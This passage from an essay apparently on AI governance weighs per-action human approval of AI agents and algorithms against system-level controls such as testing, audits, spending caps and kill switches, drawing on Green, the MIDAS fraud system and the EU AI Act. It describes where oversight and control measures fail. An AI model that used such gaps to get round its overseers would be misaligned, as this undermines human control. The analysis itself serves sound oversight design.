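Planting errors and timing every review means watching staff closely, and some of them will reasonably resent it. Faas and colleagues treat badly designed work as itself a failure of oversight, so a testing scheme that makes a dull job worse could weaken the oversight it is meant to test.

To limit the intrusion, the company should tell staff that it plants errors, as the European airport did, and agree with their representatives on who may see individual scores. If most overseers miss the same planted error, the screen or the workload is probably at fault. The company has little reason to monitor people's bodies, since Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements and heart data and found no reliable marker of whether someone would resolve a defect.

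Regulators have started to suggest such tests without requiring them. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says organisations should log overrides with the reasons for them, and document their sample sizes and tolerable error rates. It lists "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, only as an option.

One reason for caution is the work these tests require beyond the manager's four hours. Someone has to write realistic seeds, block them safely and interpret the results, which takes expertise that small companies often lack. The company would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the overseer, since either change could make the old catch rate irrelevant.

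Some oversight is also difficult to test because people disagree about the right answer. A forged invoice is clearly wrong, but two experienced recruiters may disagree about whether the supermarket chain should have rejected a particular applicant. The chain can test the supervisor by planting clear errors, such as a CV from which an agent has dropped five years of experience. For less clear cases, it could have several recruiters judge the same applications independently and measure how often they agree before it blames the supervisor for a wrong decision.

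## Judging whether an oversight requirement protects people or only legitimises automation

A company can test its accounts manager with planted frauds and find that she misses three in ten. A lawmaker has to decide whether to rely on someone like her at all, because a promise of human oversight may persuade people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected.

### Green's argument, premise by premise

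In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how officials should oversee algorithms that governments use, such as risk scores for criminal defendants.

Green's premise is that these documents treat oversight as what makes an algorithm acceptable. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven, which include the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines and the draft AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information.

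The next premise is that people can't reliably oversee automated systems. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favoured release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Automation bias persists after training, and explaining a wrong recommendation can make people trust it more.

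If that is right, the requirement leaves most of the harm in place. Green's last premise is that it reassures people anyway. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged flaws in a risk score called COMPAS but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the court has to defend the score itself.

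Green concludes that human oversight policies create "a false sense of security" and let agency leaders and vendors blame the official who made the final decision.

The evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is strong, but it has exceptions. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers also approved far fewer unsafe requests when they had better information. The claim about reassurance rests mainly on examples like *Loomis*, and Green doesn't measure how many systems governments would have rejected without the promise of a human reviewer.

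### From risk scores to agents

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. The argument is therefore about humans in the loop, and mostly about officials who consider one recommendation at a time.

Mitchell and colleagues cite Green and extend the argument to agents. They complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether anyone could do it. Their remedies, such as breaks and planted errors, are meant to make oversight work, which is compatible with Green's view because Green would accept oversight that someone had shown to work.

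*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements vary a great deal in what they can achieve, and that many fail for reasons outside the overseer's control. The law should therefore recognise which arrangements work and assign responsibility accordingly.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a related warning about Article 14 of the AI Act from the legal scholar Fink, who says that more intensive oversight may come with weaker safeguards elsewhere. In the accounts office, a vendor that can point to the manager's approval has less reason to make its agents check who sent an email.

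### Proof before deployment

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. He doesn't want governments to let the algorithm run without a human.

The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be off limits no matter how accurate the algorithm was, and Green puts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can mostly automate it. If the decision needs discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

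If the plan involves human overseers, the agency has to show that they can do the job. Until then, the default assumption is that oversight doesn't work. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find the obvious problems, then experiments with the officials who would use the system. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor oversight after launch.

The agency then publishes the report, and an elected body or a public consultation has to approve it. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

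For a fleet, the experiment has to use the planned number of agents, because an official who catches most errors when she reviews one agent's work may catch few when she oversees forty. Zhu and Cai would also measure the overseer's mental load and how well people recover from a failure once they have noticed it.

The proposal has weaknesses. An agency that wants the system will design the experiment, and Green admits that nobody has yet solved how to involve the public properly. If a vendor updates its model every month, the evidence could be out of date before the council votes. A private company has no council, so a regulator or workers' representatives would have to approve its report.

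### Nine reasons to involve a person

Green mostly judges overseers by whether they improve decisions. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that lawmakers may want a person involved for other reasons but rarely state those reasons.

Michigan used a system called MIDAS to find fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them rarely checked, and charged them with fraud. If they didn't respond, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No official was involved at any step. An audit later found that 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed.

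It is hard to know how much the reviewers helped. Out of 1,000 accusations with a 93% error rate, 930 are false and 70 are right. If reviewers had kept all 70 and let through 55 false ones, they would have caught 875 errors, and 44% of the remaining accusations would be wrong. But the cases that people reviewed may have been stronger to begin with, so the reviewers may have caught fewer errors than this. Even if they caught that many, nearly half the people accused after review had done nothing wrong.

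The table applies the nine roles to a system like MIDAS.

| Role | What the official is there to do | Does it depend on catching errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix accusations that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Partly, because someone has to notice the failure |
| Justificatory | Give the claimant reasons | No, but the official must understand the decision |
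| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | No, but it takes time for each case |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | No, but it is fair only if the official could have changed it |
| Stand-in | Show that the agency has done something | No |
| Friction | Slow the system down | No |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | No |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the system | No |

The clearest limit on Green's argument is that human review slows a system down even when the reviewer catches no mistakes. Michigan reversed 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, according to a 2017 news report that Crootof and colleagues cite. An official who signed 40 accusations a day without catching any mistakes would have needed more than four years to issue that many, so complaints about the first few hundred would have had time to reach someone. But a software cap of 40 a day would have had the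 same effect for less money, so a lawmaker who only wants to slow the system down doesn't need to require a human reviewer.

Dignity is harder to replace. Some people believe that having a machine make an important decision about someone is disrespectful in itself. Others care about what a human adds, such as a chance for a claimant to explain why she missed a letter. Evidence that officials are poor at catching errors doesn't refute either view.

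Green's point about false reassurance still applies. An official who signs 300 accusations at once hasn't considered any claimant's case, but each claimant may believe that somebody has. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. They infer that adding a person could make a decision look more legitimate even if that person gives poor reasons.

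They recommend that a rule state the role the human is meant to play, which would make false reassurance easier to detect. If Michigan wants officials to correct errors, it should measure the errors that remain. If it wants to respect claimants, it should guarantee each of them a hearing and enough of an official's time.

### Overseeing the overseers

Laux accepts much of Green's evidence. He argues that overseers fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and that institutions should be designed with both problems in mind. The idea comes from democratic theory. Voters can trust a government more when elections, courts and a free press are there to guard against the possibility that officials might misbehave.

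He separates people who influence a decision before it is made, such as the accounts manager, from those who correct or audit decisions afterwards. His six principles apply to public bodies first, but most would also suit a company:

- The organisation justifies its oversight, ideally with tests of how well people perform.
- Auditors serve limited terms, so that they don't become dependent on a client.
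- Several people share important decisions.
- No single oversight body has too much power, and such bodies check one another.
- People can appeal, and overseers may be liable for negligence.
- The organisation publishes how its oversight works and how overseers did in the tests.

Some of these measures conflict. An auditor who is rotated out after two years takes her experience with her, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum level of skill. Making overseers liable is also risky when they supervise a fleet, because it is hard to tell negligence from overload. A manager with forty agents could be sued for missing something that nobody in her position would have caught.

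The AI Act's rule on facial recognition requires two people to confirm each match, so either can block a match by refusing to confirm it. If each independently spots 70% of false matches, together they stop 91%, while three people voting by majority stop 78%. Laux, discussing this rule, argues that a group needs at least three members to judge better than one. That is true of majority votes, but the Act's rule doesn't use one.

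If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, the two-person rule blocks about 10% of them, while the majority of three blocks less than 1%. The two-person rule is still the better choice where a false match could lead to an arrest. Both figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, which they won't be if they all look at the same misleading screen.

### The argument that only system-level oversight is feasible

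Suppose Green is right about individual review. At the scale of a fleet, the sensible response may be to stop requiring it.

One person can't approve every action of a large fleet, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept in the Singapore consensus. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that the actions become harder to understand because the agents affect one another. If a law still demands approval for each action, reviewers will click "approve" without checking carefully. The company can then show the log of approvals to a court, while the reviewer takes the blame.

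Paying managers to click through approvals also uses money that could have gone to better controls. A spending cap applies to every payment, even late on a Friday when a manager may be too tired to check carefully. An engineer who finds a fault in the agents' shared instructions can correct it for all forty agents at once. A regulator can test both the cap and the correction, which it can't do with a manager's attention.

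Delay harms people too. Someone who waits six weeks for an official to approve her unemployment benefit may fall behind on her rent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that even where oversight of agents is possible, it can be burdensome enough to defeat the purpose of using agents that work by themselves.

On this view, requiring a person to approve each action is the real source of false legitimacy, because the approval is bound to be a formality. A lawmaker who cares about the people affected should instead require limits, testing, monitoring and audits.

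### Who chose the scale?

The argument is convincing if forty agents have to run at full speed under one person, but the company chose that ratio and could hire more reviewers or run fewer agents.

The 2019 definition of human in command includes the decision not to use a system. If nobody can oversee a fleet at its present size, one legitimate answer is not to run it at that size. Green reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy, arguing that if an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

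The cost of oversight doesn't settle the matter either. Many safety rules make a business smaller or less profitable. If a fleet makes money only when nobody checks it, the people it harms are covering part of its costs.

Sometimes the scale is outside the organisation's control. A recession can send hundreds of thousands of people to an unemployment agency within weeks, and an agency that slowed down to approve every step would leave them without money. A ship's defensive gun has to fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Lawmakers should therefore ask who would suffer if the fleet of agents were smaller or slower. If it would mainly be the company's shareholders, the company should have to justify the scale.

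An organisation can also make different kinds of decisions at different speeds. Michigan could have let software approve straightforward claims within minutes and held every fraud accusation until an official had reviewed it. Only the few claimants who had committed fraud would have lost anything from that delay.

An approval requirement doesn't have to halt the whole fleet. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes software that holds back only the actions that depend on the one awaiting approval. In the accounts office, an unapproved change to a supplier's bank details would hold up only that supplier's payments.

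Requiring a person to approve every action of a large fleet is usually a bad rule, because most actions are harmless. The feasibility argument holds to that extent, but it doesn't show that a person can't approve the few actions that could ruin someone, or that the fleet has to be as large as it is.

### False legitimacy at the level of the system

A system-level duty can also give people false reassurance, because companies can comply only on paper and some required controls may not work. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that kill switches and rollbacks (undoing what a system has done) may be ineffective for agents, for instance when their actions are irreversible. A law that required a kill switch could lead the public to believe that someone can always undo the damage.

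Green also argues that effective oversight can make an unjust system harder to oppose. If a city showed that its facial recognition was accurate and well supervised, critics who think the police shouldn't track people at all would find it harder to be heard. A well-run audit programme raises this problem at least as much as a good human reviewer does. Green's own proposal raises it too, because a council's vote would give the system more legitimacy than a clerk's signature would.

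False reassurance may also last longer at this level. A person has reason to complain if a reviewer approves an obviously wrong accusation against them, but an audit that samples the wrong cases or measures the wrong thing affects nobody in particular, so its flaws may go unnoticed for years.

For either kind of duty, a lawmaker can ask what result would force the organisation to stop using the system. A requirement that a system could meet with a 93% error rate protects nobody. The duty should specify the failure rate that triggers suspension and the official who must order it. Regulators should publish suspensions along with approvals and refusals.

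### Two duties applied to one system

MIDAS carried out a chain of steps that an agency might now give to a fleet of AI agents. The table compares two duties that Michigan's lawmakers could have imposed. It covers the 44,000 cases that the state later reversed and assumes that a careful review takes an hour and costs $50.

| | An official must approve each accusation | The agency must prove that the system works, and keep checking |
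|---|---|---|
| Error prevention | Could stop a false accusation before it took effect, but 44% of those that people reviewed were still wrong | A trial of 20 accusations would have shown about 19 to be wrong |
| Accountability | Tends to fall on the official who signed | Falls on whoever approved the launch |
| Individual redress | Possible before the decision, if the official has to hear the claimant | None, unless the law adds a right of appeal |
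| Cost | 44,000 hours, or $2.2 million | 20 hours for the trial, plus regular sampling |

The system-level duty prevents more errors here because MIDAS was wrong so often. An afternoon or two of checking would have been enough to cancel the launch. If the system had been wrong only 1% of the time, a trial of 20 cases would probably have found no errors, and 44,000 accusations would have included 440 false ones. Those 440 people would have needed someone to review their individual cases. Officials who saw 99 correct accusations for each false one might not have caught many of the errors, so the agency would also have had to test its reviewers.

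Requiring human approval is the weaker duty for accountability unless the law also covers the people who bought and configured the system. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for dividing duties between provider and user in a way that left nobody responsible for the human and the machine together. The final Act gives deployers more duties, including training and supporting their overseers. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers still doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. In Michigan, liability could then have fallen on the managers and contractors who decided that MIDAS needed no reviewer.

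Neither duty is enough by itself to provide redress. Green notes that a right to request human review puts the burden on people after a decision has harmed them, and many don't know they have that right. Claimants who never saw the questionnaire couldn't have asked for a review. An agency that monitored the whole system might have noticed how few people replied and asked why, but that would not have returned anyone's wages. The law would also have needed to require proof that a notice had reached the claimant before the state took any money.

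Approval costs far more than a trial, but it would have been feasible. Reviewing all 44,000 cases would have taken about 26 people a year and cost roughly a tenth of what Michigan refunded.

After a class-action lawsuit, Michigan committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. Green distrusts this kind of promise, and the 44% error rate suggests he is right to. The state could strengthen its commitment by checking a random sample of the accusations its officials approve, publishing the share that turn out to be wrong, and issuing no new ones whenever that share exceeds a preset limit.
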